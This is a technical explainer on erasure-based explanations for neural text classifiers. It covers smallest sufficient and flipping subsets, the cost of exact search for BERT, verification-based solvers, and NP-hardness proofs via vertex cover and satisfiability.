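# Erasure as an attribution objective: why the smallest subset of input words that decides a prediction is intractable to find

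## What does it mean to explain a prediction by erasing words?

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as positive or negative for a film review. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks. They split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector of numbers, and use those vectors to compute a probability for each possible label. The label with the highest probability is the prediction. One run of the network on one input is called a forward pass. BERT, which Google researchers published in 2018, is a neural network that learned to represent text by predicting tokens hidden behind a special mask token. With a small output layer and further training on labelled examples, it becomes a classifier. Researchers have tested many explanation methods on such classifiers.

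Feature attribution tries to identify which words produced a prediction, such as a probability of 0.97 for "positive". The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes it as splitting a single prediction into contributions, typically one number per input feature. In text, the features are usually tokens, and the numbers are usually shown as a heatmap over the sentence.

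Erasure explains a prediction with a set of words, without scoring them. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) define a subset of the input tokens as irrelevant if it can be removed without affecting the prediction. The name "erasure" goes back to *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, in which Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased single dimensions of word vectors, hidden units and whole words, and observed how each erasure affected the output.

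The idea of explaining something by removing it is much older than neural networks. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, connect it with John Stuart Mill's method of difference and with subtractive counterfactual reasoning, in which a person judges whether something mattered by imagining the situation without it. They found the same principle in 26 existing explanation methods, and showed that each method is defined by how it removes a feature, which model behaviour it examines, and how it summarises the result. Explaining a prediction by erasing words requires the same three choices, and papers that use the term "erasure" make them differently.

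### Removing a token

Let the input be x = (x_1, ..., x_n), where n is the number of tokens, and let f be the model, which maps x to a list of label probabilities f(x). To erase words, we choose a set S of positions to keep. The erased input x_S has the original tokens at the positions in S and a replacement value at each of the others. One more forward pass gives f(x_S), and the gap between f(x) and f(x_S) measures what the erased tokens contributed jointly.

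Most networks have no built-in way to handle a gap in the input, so something has to go there. The usual candidates, most of which Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compare with one another, are these:

- Nothing at all. The token disappears and the rest of the text closes up, so x_S is shorter than x. Li and colleagues do this when they look for groups of words that decide a label.
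- The zero vector. The position stays, with zeros in place of the token's vector.
- A special token, typically BERT's mask token. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, consider this an intuitive choice for language classifiers, because pre-training already uses the mask token for missing text.
- An average vector. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, put in the mean value of the feature over the data.
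- A learned vector. De Cao and colleagues object that the zero vector works only if zero happens to carry no information, and train a replacement vector instead.
- Sampled words. The researcher fills the gap with words that could have stood there and averages the model's predictions over them.

Hase and colleagues also try leaving the text unchanged and altering the attention mask, which controls which tokens the network can use when processing the others. The replacement value can change which tokens appear relevant, so a statement like "these four words are enough" is incomplete without a description of what replaced the other words.

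An erasure objective also has to define when the remaining words are enough to decide the prediction. Under the loosest condition, the erased input must get the same label as the original. Carter and colleagues instead require the model's score for the decision to stay at or above a threshold, which was 0.85 in one of their experiments on beer reviews. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, require the whole list of probabilities to stay within a fixed distance of the original, on average over the replacement values.

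A cut-down text can meet one of these conditions and badly fail another. Suppose a two-label model gives a review a 0.99 probability of being positive, and gives a cut-down version 0.51. The label is the same, but the probability is below the threshold of 0.85, and the two lists of probabilities differ by 0.96 in total (0.48 for each label), which would exceed any reasonable bound. Or suppose the probability starts at 0.60 and rises to 0.95 once half the words are erased. The label and threshold conditions are both met, but the distance is 0.70. A bound on distance rules out large changes in either direction, including those that make the model more confident.

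### Two problems with one name

The idea of explaining a text classification by the words whose removal would change it predates the neural work. The working paper *Explaining Documents' Classifications* (Martens and Provost, 2011) proposed methods for explaining how a program had classified a document. The journal version, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, applies the idea to web pages that advertisers want to avoid. In that version, an explanation is a set of words that changes the page's class when all of them are removed, but not when only some of them are. For one page labelled as adult content, the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". "Welcome" is probably in the set because such sites often greet visitors with a notice asking them to confirm their age.

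Li and colleagues turned this into an explicit minimisation for neural networks. With D for the set of erased words and |D| for how many there are, the problem is:

minimise |D| subject to label(x without D) ≠ label(x)

A solution, called a smallest flipping subset, is a set of the fewest tokens whose erasure changes the predicted label. Checking every combination of words is infeasible for long texts, so they trained a second model by reinforcement learning to pick the words, with a reward that shrank as the number of erased words grew. They ran it on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which averaged about 120 words and had separate ratings for value, rooms, service and location. Of their two classifiers, the recurrent network needed more erasures than the memory network before its label flipped, and the erased passages sometimes concerned the wrong aspect of the hotel. They took this as a point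 in favour of the memory network. They may be right, but the word-picking model only approximates the smallest subset, so some of the difference could come from how it picked the words.

The other problem is to find the fewest tokens that have to stay. De Cao and colleagues write it for a whole dataset, since they train one network to produce masks for every input, but for a single input it reduces to:

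minimise |S| subject to divergence(f(x), f(x_S)) ≤ m

Here |S| is the number of kept tokens, the divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and m is a tolerance that the researcher sets in advance. Any S that meets the condition is a sufficient subset, and a solution is a smallest sufficient subset. The tokens outside a solution form a largest removable subset, so keeping as few tokens as possible is the same task as removing as many as possible.

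Both problems are sometimes described with phrases like "the smallest set of words that can be removed", which is misleading. Read literally, the smallest set that can be removed without changing the prediction is the empty set. The phrase makes sense only as a loose reference to either the smallest sufficient subset, which leaves the most words to erase, or the smallest flipping subset.

The difference is easiest to see in pictures. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (2017) defines the same pair for images, as the smallest region that alone allows a confident classification and the smallest region whose removal prevents one. For a photograph of seals, part of one animal's face with its whiskers was enough for more than 90% confidence. The region that had to be removed was much larger, because it had to include every visible part of the seals.

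If "the prediction holds" means that the label stays the same, we can find both the smallest sufficient subset and the smallest flipping subset by marking every possible set of kept words as sufficient or insufficient. The smallest sufficient subset is the set with the fewest words among those marked sufficient. The smallest flipping subset consists of the words left out of the largest set marked insufficient.

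Keeping every token is always sufficient, as Bassan and colleagues note, so a smallest sufficient subset always exists. It can be empty if the model gives the same label to a fully erased text. Carter and colleagues return no subset for such default decisions because, they argue, it is hard to say what in the input was responsible. A flipping subset may not exist, for example when a classifier labels every text "negative".

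### A five-word example

The words of the review "Highly recommended, worth every penny" can be numbered from 1 to 5. A hypothetical classifier answers "positive" if words 1 and 2 are both present, or if words 3, 4 and 5 are all present, and "negative" otherwise. Each word is one token, and erasing a word replaces it with a blank that doesn't count toward either phrase.

A five-word review has 32 possible sets of kept words, counting the empty set. Eight of them contain words 1 and 2, and four contain words 3, 4 and 5. The full review is in both groups, so 8 + 4 − 1 = 11 of the 32 sets are sufficient.

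| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest sufficient subset | fewest kept words that preserve the prediction | {1, 2} |
| Largest removable subset | its complement | {3, 4, 5} |
| Irreducible subset | sufficient, with no sufficient proper subset | {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5} |
| Smallest flipping subset | fewest words whose erasure changes the label | any pair with one word from {1, 2} and one from {3, 4, 5} |

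Erasing one word never flips the label, because it always leaves one phrase intact. Erasing two words flips it if one comes from each phrase, which gives six equally good answers (2 × 3).

The set {3, 4, 5} shows why "smallest" and "irreducible" need separate words. The set is irreducible because removing any part of "worth every penny" leaves a remainder that no longer supports the prediction. But it contains three words, and the smallest set that supports the prediction contains two. The literature tends to call both properties "minimal", which is confusing. Martens and Provost distinguish them, and use "minimum-sized" only for an explanation when no other explanation is shorter.

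Multiple irreducible subsets also occur outside toy examples. In one beer review, Carter and colleagues found three non-overlapping sets of words, each enough on its own for the model to predict a positive aroma rating. They report all such sets together, as separate pieces of evidence for one decision. Reporting only the shortest set would leave out most of the evidence the model could have used.

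In the toy classifier, adding words back never destroys a positive prediction, so dropping each word in turn is enough to check whether a subset is irreducible. Real models don't guarantee this. For example, a model might rate "not bad" as positive, "not" alone and "bad" alone as negative, and a blank input as positive. Removing either word changes the prediction but removing both does not, so "not bad" passes the one-at-a-time check without being irreducible. The guarantee that Carter and colleagues prove for their search procedure covers only the removal of one word at a time.

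### Baseline, probabilistic and robust sufficiency

So far we have replaced each erased token with a single fixed value. Bassan and colleagues call this "baseline sufficiency" and distinguish it from two stricter notions. We write z for the values that fill the erased positions.

- S is a baseline sufficient subset if the label stays the same for one particular z, such as a row of mask tokens.
- S is a probabilistic sufficient subset if the label stays the same with probability at least 1 − δ when z comes from a stated distribution and the tokens in S keep their values.
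- S is a robust sufficient subset if the label stays the same for every z in a stated domain. In their definition the domain is a ball of some radius around the original input, in the space of the input's numerical values.

"Worth every penny" shows how baseline, robust and probabilistic sufficiency differ. If mask tokens fill the first two positions, an ordinary sentiment classifier will probably predict "positive", which makes the three words baseline sufficient. If the domain contains all pairs of English words, it includes "not remotely", and a classifier that handles negation should change its prediction for that pair. That one pair is enough to make robust sufficiency fail. Probabilistic sufficiency depends on how often such pairs occur. If 4% of the sampled pairs reverse the label, the subset passes at δ = 0.05 and fails at δ = 0.01.

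The robust notion implies the baseline one if its domain includes the baseline. A small ball around the original vectors may well not include the mask token's vector, and then neither notion implies the other. The notions also differ in how much computation is needed to check one candidate subset. A baseline check takes one forward pass. A probabilistic check in practice means estimating a frequency from many samples, and a robust check is itself a hard verification problem. Bassan and colleagues consider robust sufficiency useful mainly in safety-critical systems, where a single counterexample may matter.

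Work on erasing words from text mostly uses the baseline notion. Li and colleagues delete the token, Carter and colleagues replace it with an average vector, and De Cao and colleagues replace it with a learned one. Each method erases a given token in only one way, so one forward pass is enough to check whether a subset is sufficient.

### Why the objective attracts

Erasure's main attraction is that it has a stated goal. De Cao and colleagues contrast it with methods that infer a token's importance from a network's attention weights (the internal numbers that set how strongly tokens draw on one another) or by passing scores backwards through its layers according to some rule. These methods cannot guarantee that the network does not use a token with a low score. With erasure, anyone can check whether a set of words was dispensable by blanking it out and running the model again. The test doesn't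 require access to the network's internals, so it also works on a model behind a commercial interface.

This matters more because attribution methods disagree so much. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. When methods disagree, it is often unclear what would make one of them right. But two exact searches for a smallest sufficient subset must return sets of the same size if they use the same replacement value and the same condition. If the sizes differ, at least one search has a bug. Erasure's assumptions are few enough to state in one line, though Sarpong and Commey would add that every attribution method, including erasure, makes some.

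Other methods also rely on erasure. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) treats the gradient, which measures how the output responds to tiny changes in a word's vector, as an approximation to removing the word. The gradient needs less computation because one forward and backward pass scores every word, while actual removal takes a forward pass for each.

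Erasure is also used to evaluate explanations. In *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) score an explanation by how far the model's confidence in its prediction falls when the selected words are removed (comprehensiveness) and by whether those words alone contain enough to support the prediction (sufficiency). They propose the scores as a starting point and consider how to measure faithfulness an open question. Hase and colleagues define sufficiency as the drop in confidence when only the selected words remain, so lower is better, and average it over explanations that keep 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. Their score measures how the prediction changes for a set number of words, whereas the search problem is to find the fewest words that preserve the prediction.

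The five-word review shows that a subset can do best on one score and worst on the other. Suppose the classifier's confidence in "positive" is always 1 or 0. The smallest sufficient subset, "highly recommended", has a perfect sufficiency score because keeping only those words leaves confidence at 1. Its comprehensiveness is zero, the worst possible in this example, because the classifier still predicts "positive" from "worth every penny". A smallest flipping subset, such as "highly" and "penny", has the best comprehensiveness and the worst sufficiency, because confidence drops to 0 whether the pair is removed or kept alone.

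Hase and colleagues point out that picking the tokens with the best possible score is a search over subsets. In 2021, they knew of only a few earlier papers that had used search to find explanations.

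## How many subsets are there, and how far can exact search go?

An exact search has to consider both keeping and erasing each token, so a text of n tokens has 2^n possible sets of kept tokens, and each additional token doubles the number. The five-word review had 32. A sentence of 25 tokens has 33.6 million, and a text of 50 tokens has about 1.1 × 10^15. A hotel review of 120 words, the average length in the data of Li and colleagues, has about 1.3 × 10^36 if each word is one token.

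An input of n tokens has C(n,k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) subsets of size k, which is far fewer than the total number of subsets when k is small. C(50,5) is 2.1 million and C(120,5) is 191 million, and a computer can check that many. But C(50,10) is 10 billion, and C(120,10) is 116 trillion. Restricting the search to small subsets therefore helps only if the answer is small, and nobody knows in advance how many tokens it will contain.

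### From counts to running time

Search time also depends on how long one forward pass takes. The figures below are our rough estimates for BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models.

1. BERT-base has 12 layers and represents each token with 768 numbers, according to the settings that De Cao and colleagues list. A layer of this type has about 12 × 768² parameters, a third of them in the attention part and the rest in the feed-forward part. Twelve layers have 12 × 12 × 768² ≈ 85 million.
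2. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes about 170 million operations per token.
3. A pass over 25 tokens takes 25 × 170 million ≈ 4.25 billion operations.
4. Testing all 33.6 million subsets takes about 1.4 × 10^17 operations.
5. At a sustained 10^14 operations per second, that is about 1,430 seconds, or 24 minutes.

The parameter count fits the total of 110 million that *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) gives for BERT. Most of the other 25 million are in a table of vectors, one for each of about 30,000 vocabulary entries, which the model looks up with almost no arithmetic. The estimate leaves out attention's comparisons between pairs of tokens, which add less than 3% even at 120 tokens. The rate of 10^14 is an assumption, roughly what one data-centre graphics processor can sustain when it handles many inputs at once.

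The same calculation gives these counts and times for longer texts:

| Tokens | All subsets | At most 10 tokens kept | At most 5 tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 33.6 million; 24 minutes | 7.1 million; 5 minutes | 68,406; 3 seconds |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^12; 2.4 years | 1.2 billion; 23 hours | 760,099; 52 seconds |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10^15; 3,000 years | 13 billion; 13 days | 2.4 million; 3 minutes |
| 120 | 1.3 × 10^36; 9 × 10^24 years | 1.3 × 10^14; 820 years | 199 million; 11 hours |

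Better hardware helps only a little. A thousand processors working in parallel could search inputs just under ten tokens longer than one processor could in the same time.

The search time depends on how tokens are erased. The table assumes that a mask token replaces each erased token, so every pass covers the full length of the text. If the search deletes erased tokens instead, a pass over five kept tokens takes the same time however long the original text was, and the 11 hours in the last row fall to about half an hour. For the search through all subsets, deletion only halves the time, because the average subset contains half the tokens.

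### Searching from the smallest set upward

The columns for five and ten tokens matter because an exact search can often stop early. It tests the empty set first, then every single token, then every pair, and so on. For any model, the first set that preserves the prediction is a smallest sufficient subset, because the search has already rejected every smaller set. In the five-word review, the search tests the empty set, the five single words and then {1, 2}, so it finishes after seven passes.

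A search for the smallest flipping subset works the same way, except that it erases one token, then two, and so on until the label changes. It has to try all combinations of words only in the worst case, although Li and colleagues say that finding the optimum requires enumerating them all. If erasing three words flips the label of a 120-word review, the search finishes within about 290,000 passes.

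The smallest subset is also small in a question-answering example from De Cao and colleagues. The input is a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl and a two-sentence passage, 38 words in all. Their exact search kept essentially only the answer, "Stanford University". There are 275 billion subsets of 38 words, but only 742 have two words or fewer.

The search becomes infeasible when the smallest sufficient subset is large. If that subset contains 25 of 50 tokens, the search goes through about half of all subsets before finding it. Starting from the full text and erasing tokens doesn't solve this. Even if no set of 30 tokens is sufficient, a set of 20 might be, so the search can't safely stop at 30.

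### What pruning needs

A search could skip most sets if the classifier were monotone, meaning that adding words back to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, as in the five-word example. Then, if a set failed, all its subsets would fail too, because a sufficient subset would have made the larger set sufficient. One pass on a failed set of m tokens would therefore eliminate 2^m sets, including the set itself.

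Suppose that erasing only the seventh token of a 50-token text changes the prediction. The other 49 tokens then form a failed set, so every sufficient subset must contain the seventh. This single pass eliminates half of the 1.1 × 10^15 candidates.

Monotonicity also makes it easy to find an irreducible subset. The search tries removing each token in turn and drops it if the prediction stays the same, which takes n passes through the model. A token that cannot be dropped from a larger set cannot be dropped from a smaller one later, so the search never has to test it again. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts this linear number of checks with the optimisation methods needed to find the smallest subset.

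Pruning doesn't always make the search for the smallest subset feasible, even when the classifier is monotone. In a 50-token text, for example, every set of 26 or more tokens might be sufficient, along with exactly one set of 25, while all other sets fail. A failed set of 25 tokens rules out only smaller sets, so a search that can only run the model might have to test nearly all 126 trillion sets of 25 before it finds the sufficient one.

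### Real models need not be monotone

De Cao and colleagues trained a small network to decide whether one digit occurs more often than another in a sequence. For example, a classifier that does this correctly answers yes when asked whether the sequence 8, 1, 8 has more 8s than 1s. In this example, erasing a digit replaces it with a blank that counts as neither 8 nor 1.

The first 8 is sufficient alone, since one 8 is more than no 1s. Adding the 1 produces a tie, which changes the answer to no, and adding the last 8 changes it back to yes. A search that relies on monotonicity would discard the first 8 because {8, 1} fails, and the last 8 for the same reason. It would then return both 8s as the smallest sufficient subset, although one is enough.

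Sentiment classifiers can behave like this too, because reviews often contain words that count against the overall verdict. Li and colleagues listed words whose erasure improved a recurrent network's prediction. The top word was "revelatory", from the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", and erasing it made the network more confident in the correct label. Putting such a word back lowers the probability of that label, and changes the label if the probability was already close to the boundary. With a fixed replacement value, an exact search therefore cannot prune failed sets unless someone has shown that the model is monotone.

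Bassan and colleagues distinguish three notions of sufficiency, and only the robust one, which covers every permitted replacement, is monotone for every model. Keeping one more token leaves fewer positions to replace, so every replacement allowed for the larger set was already allowed for the smaller set and left the prediction unchanged. If any digit can replace an erased one in 8, 1, 8, the first 8 is no longer sufficient, because two 1s could fill the other positions. The smallest robust sufficient subset is both 8s.

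Probabilistic sufficiency doesn't have this guarantee. If random digits from 0 to 9 fill the gaps, keeping only the first 8 preserves the answer 83% of the time. Keeping the 1 as well reduces this to 10%, because the last digit then has to be an 8.

### Exact search on sentences of up to 25 words

To check how close learned masks come to the true optima, De Cao and colleagues ran an exact search on a small sentiment classifier. It used a single-layer GRU, a recurrent network that reads a text one token at a time and is far smaller than BERT. They tested it on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, but used only sentences of up to 25 words, 54% of the data, because the search was prohibitive for longer ones.

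By the estimate above, checking every subset for 600 sentences of 25 tokens would take about ten days on BERT-base. But BERT splits rarer words into pieces, so a sentence of 25 words usually has more than 25 tokens. At 30 tokens, one sentence would take 15 hours instead of 24 minutes. These are worst cases, and a search that stops at the first success may take much less time.

### Exact solvers for robust explanations

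The longest texts with exact answers come from a search for robust sufficient subsets, where pruning is valid. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) assigns each word a weight and looks for the set of words with the lowest total weight that guarantees the prediction. If every word has the same weight, the result is a smallest robust sufficient subset.

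A guarantee against all possible replacements would usually require keeping the whole text, so the search limits which replacements are permitted. One option is a small ball around each word's vector. The other is the smallest box containing the vectors of the k nearest words. The prediction has to hold for every point in the box, including points that don't correspond to any word. This makes checking faster, but a subset can fail because of one of those points, so the result may be larger than necessary.

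Checking one candidate means proving that the prediction holds for infinitely many inputs, which no number of forward passes can do. La Malfa and colleagues use two existing verification programs, Marabou and Neurify. Each program either proves this or returns a counterexample, an input with the same kept words but a different label.

One of their two algorithms turns each counterexample into a requirement. If changing certain words altered the label, every robust sufficient subset must contain at least one of those words. The algorithm then proposes the smallest set that meets all the requirements so far, known as a minimum hitting set, and checks it. The five-word classifier shows the steps, with a blank as the only permitted replacement:

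1. There are no requirements yet, so the algorithm proposes the empty set. This fails, and erasing words 1 and 3 is enough to flip the label. Every sufficient subset must therefore contain word 1 or word 3.
2. It proposes {1}. This fails because erasing words 2 and 3 flips the label, so the subset must also contain word 2 or word 3.
3. It proposes {3}. This fails because erasing words 1 and 4 flips the label, so the subset must also contain word 1 or word 4.
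4. No single word meets all three requirements, but {1, 2} does, and it passes the check.

The answer must be a smallest sufficient subset, because every sufficient subset meets the requirements and no single word does. The algorithm could also have proposed {1, 3} in the last step, but that set would have failed and produced another requirement.

Counterexamples that change few words are the most useful, because they leave fewer ways to meet the requirement. La Malfa and colleagues added a routine that looks for them by changing a few words at a time. It reduced the running time for the review "this one is not nearly as dreadful as expected" from 115 seconds to 10. On several other short texts, the search hit the two-hour limit without the routine and took between 79 seconds and 25 minutes with it.

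The second algorithm searches for the largest set of words that can vary without changing the prediction. It takes one word at a time, tries both letting it vary and keeping it fixed, and abandons a branch that can no longer beat the best result so far. Its running time is still exponential in the worst case. It solved the "dreadful" review in 0.44 seconds but took 931 seconds on a misspelled tweet that the improved hitting-set algorithm solved in 159 seconds, so neither algorithm is always faster.

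Running time rises steeply with the range of permitted replacements. For balls around the word vectors, La Malfa and colleagues report these averages:

| Radius of the ball | Words in the explanation | Second algorithm | Hitting sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 8 seconds | 64 seconds |
| 0.05 | 5.5 | 3 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 0.1 | 7.5 | 42 minutes | 59 minutes |

The spread around most of these times is almost as large as the average. A larger radius can also make the answer useless. For the ten-word review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", the smallest explanation at a radius of 0.1 was the entire review.

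The experiments covered 40 texts from each of three datasets. The tweets and the Stanford sentences had 10 to 50 words, and the film reviews had 25 to 100. These lengths go well beyond 25 words, but the networks were tiny, with at most six layers and about 20,000 parameters, and only five numbers in each word vector. BERT-base has over 4,000 times as many parameters, even without counting its vocabulary table.

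La Malfa and colleagues also tested whether explanations from Anchors, a popular method that looks for words that preserve the prediction with high probability, are robust. On the Stanford sentences, with a fully connected network, the explanations preserved the prediction for 99.6% of sampled replacements on average, but only 12.5% of the explanations were robust. They acknowledge that Anchors was not designed to guarantee robustness. Their solver can repair an explanation that isn't robust by adding the fewest words that make it so.

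### Later solvers and the smallest subset

More recent work on larger networks no longer looks for the smallest subset. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) try to drop each feature once, using a verification program to check every step, and end with an irreducible subset. To speed up the checks, they merge neurons that behave similarly and track the possible error. A subset that passes on the reduced network also passes on the original, but a failure is inconclusive, so they try again with a somewhat larger network. Their experiments are mainly on image classifiers. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes this one-by-one deletion as the standard approach for general neural networks.

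The subset that deletion returns depends on the order in which it tries the features. In the five-word review, starting with word 1 leads to {3, 4, 5}, while starting with word 3 leads to the smaller set {1, 2}.

For linear models, the smallest subset is easy to find. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) studies linear classifiers that can abstain when confidence is low. For a positive prediction, its method starts from the lowest score the model could give if every feature were free to vary. Fixing a feature at its actual value raises this lowest score by a set amount, and these amounts add up. The method sorts the features by how much they contribute and fixes the largest first until the prediction is guaranteed. If this takes k features, no k − 1 features can be enough, because the k − 1 largest contributions together fell short. Sorting works because each feature's contribution stays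 the same whichever others are fixed. In a network where "not" changes the effect of "bad", a word's contribution depends on which other words are fixed, so the words have no single order to sort them into.

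## Is there a shortcut that avoids trying the subsets?

For a linear model, we can sort the words by their contributions instead of searching through subsets. A similar shortcut for neural networks would avoid the enormous number of subsets counted in the last section. But complexity theory, which studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, gives strong reasons to believe that no fast method works for every network and every text.

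### P, NP and the second level of the hierarchy

Complexity theory usually works with yes-or-no questions. The one for erasure is:

Given a network f, a text x of n tokens, a replacement value and a number k, is there a sufficient subset of at most k tokens?

If we had a fast method for finding the smallest sufficient subset, we could also answer this question quickly by comparing the size of that subset with k. So finding the subset is at least as hard as answering the question.

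The class P contains the questions that some algorithm answers in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. Doubling n multiplies n³ by eight but squares 2^n. The input here includes the network's weights as well as the text.

A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The erasure question is in NP when the replacement value is fixed, because the subset itself is the proof. To check it, we count its tokens, run one forward pass and compare the label with the original. A "no" has no obvious short proof, because showing that no ten tokens are enough seems to require ruling out every set of ten.

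Every problem in P is also in NP. Nobody has proved that NP contains anything outside P, but most computer scientists believe it does. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Researchers have identified thousands of NP-complete problems, from scheduling to logic, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

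The usual way to prove that a problem is NP-hard is to reduce a known NP-hard problem to it. A reduction is a fast procedure that translates each instance of the known problem into an instance of the new one with the same answer. A fast method for the new problem would then solve the known one quickly too.

Robust sufficiency leads to a harder type of question: is there a subset such that every permitted replacement keeps the label? The subset alone no longer proves that the answer is yes, because someone still has to check every replacement. Questions of the form "is there ... such that for every ..." belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. An algorithm for NP could solve them if it also got instant answers to other NP questions. Most researchers believe that the hardest problems in Σ₂ᵖ are harder than anything in NP.

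### A network that encodes vertex cover

A short reduction from vertex cover shows that the erasure question is NP-hard for neural networks. A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges, and a vertex cover is a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every edge. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that deciding whether a graph has a vertex cover of at most k nodes is NP-complete.

The recipe turns any graph with at least one edge into a small network. The network uses a standard neural network function, ReLU(a), which equals a when a is positive and 0 otherwise.

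1. The network has one input per node. In the original text every input is 1, and erasing an input sets it to 0.
2. For each edge between nodes u and v, the network has a hidden unit that computes ReLU(1 − x_u − x_v).
3. The network adds up the hidden units. It predicts "positive" if the sum is below 1/2, and "negative" otherwise.

An edge's hidden unit computes ReLU(−1) = 0 if we keep both ends of the edge, ReLU(0) = 0 if we keep one, and ReLU(1) = 1 if we erase both. The sum therefore counts the edges whose ends are both erased.

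The full text gives a sum of 0, so the original prediction is "positive". A set of kept tokens preserves this prediction exactly when every edge keeps at least one end, which is the definition of a vertex cover. So the smallest sufficient subset is the smallest vertex cover.

A simple example is a ring of five nodes with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–1. Each node touches two edges, so two nodes can cover at most four of the five. If we keep only nodes 1 and 3, edge 4–5 loses both ends, the sum is 1 and the prediction changes to "negative". Keeping nodes 1, 3 and 4 covers every edge, so the smallest sufficient subset has three tokens.

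The network has one hidden unit per edge, so translating a graph into a network takes polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for finding the smallest sufficient subset in every network would therefore solve vertex cover, and every other problem in NP, in polynomial time. The erasure question is itself in NP, so it is NP-complete.

This network is monotone, because putting a token back can only lower the hidden units. An irreducible subset is therefore easy to find, but the smallest one is still hard to find. The two can also differ greatly in size. In a star-shaped graph, where one central node is joined to ten others, the central node alone is a vertex cover. If one-by-one deletion starts with the central node's token, it removes that token and must then keep the tokens for all ten outer nodes, which form an irreducible subset ten times as large as the smallest one.

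### The mirror construction for flipping subsets

Changing the hidden units slightly gives the same result for the smallest flipping subset. Each edge now gets a unit that computes ReLU(x_u + x_v − 1), which is 1 if both ends are present and 0 otherwise. The network predicts "positive" if the sum of these units is above 1/2, which happens whenever at least one edge still has both its ends.

To flip the label, we have to erase at least one end of every edge. The erased tokens must therefore form a vertex cover, and the smallest subset that flips the label is the smallest vertex cover. In the ring of five, erasing nodes 1 and 3 leaves edge 4–5 intact, so the label stays the same. Erasing 1, 3 and 4 leaves only nodes 2 and 5, which aren't joined, so the label flips.

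Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study the closely related problem of deciding whether flipping at most k of a model's inputs, each 0 or 1, can change its output. They prove that this problem is NP-complete for networks with hidden layers. In the construction above, every input starts at 1 and erasure sets it to 0, so erasing a token is the same as flipping its value.

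### When even an irreducible subset is hard to find

For a fixed replacement value, the proof in Bassan and colleagues' *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* starts from a different problem, the satisfiability of logical formulas, which is the classic NP-complete problem. The formula is a list of clauses, each joining some variables or their negations with "or". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true.

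Their reduction first sets every variable to true. If that satisfies the formula, the answer is already known. Otherwise, it builds a network that predicts "positive" when the formula is true or when every input is 1. A network can compute this rule because ReLU units can compute logical operations. For inputs of 0 and 1, for example, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes "a and b", and 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) computes "a or b".

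The text to explain consists of all 1s, and erasing a token sets it to 0. Keeping a subset of tokens sets their variables to true and the rest to false. The full text is always "positive" because of the extra rule. A smaller sufficient subset exists only if some other choice of values satisfies the formula. Anyone who could decide whether n − 1 or fewer tokens are enough could therefore decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

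Suppose the formula has three clauses: "x₁", "not x₂" and "not x₃". Keeping only the first token satisfies all three, so {1} is sufficient. But every pair of tokens fails because it includes token 2 or 3. A method that deletes one token at a time therefore stops immediately and returns the whole text, although token 1 alone would be enough.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) uses the same construction to show that finding just one irreducible subset is NP-hard, even with a single fixed replacement value. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the full text is the only sufficient subset. If the formula is satisfiable, a smaller subset is also sufficient, so the full text is not irreducible. A method that finds an irreducible subset therefore returns the full text exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

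This is compatible with the fast deletion procedure for monotone models, because the network here is not monotone.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* shows that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a flipping subset exists. This is because, if the network's label is the value of a formula that is false when all its variables are true, some set of erasures changes the label exactly when the formula is satisfiable. By contrast, a sufficient subset always exists, because the full text is one.

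The same paper finds that some explanations of a model's overall behaviour are easier to find. These explanations are sets of features that preserve predictions on average over a dataset. Knowing one more feature can be misleading about a particular input, but it can't make the average worse. This objective is therefore monotone, and deleting features one at a time finds an irreducible set in polynomial time. This is of little use for erasing words, because the features would have to be token positions, and the seventh token of one review is unrelated to the seventh token of another.

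### Is a nearly smallest subset easier?

A subset slightly larger than the smallest one might be good enough. For the vertex-cover network, a simple method always finds a subset with at most twice as many tokens as the smallest one. It picks an edge with neither end in the set, adds both ends, and repeats until every edge is covered. This limit holds because the picked edges share no nodes and any vertex cover needs at least one end of each. In the ring of five, the method might pick edges 1–2 and 3–4 and keep four tokens, although three are enough.

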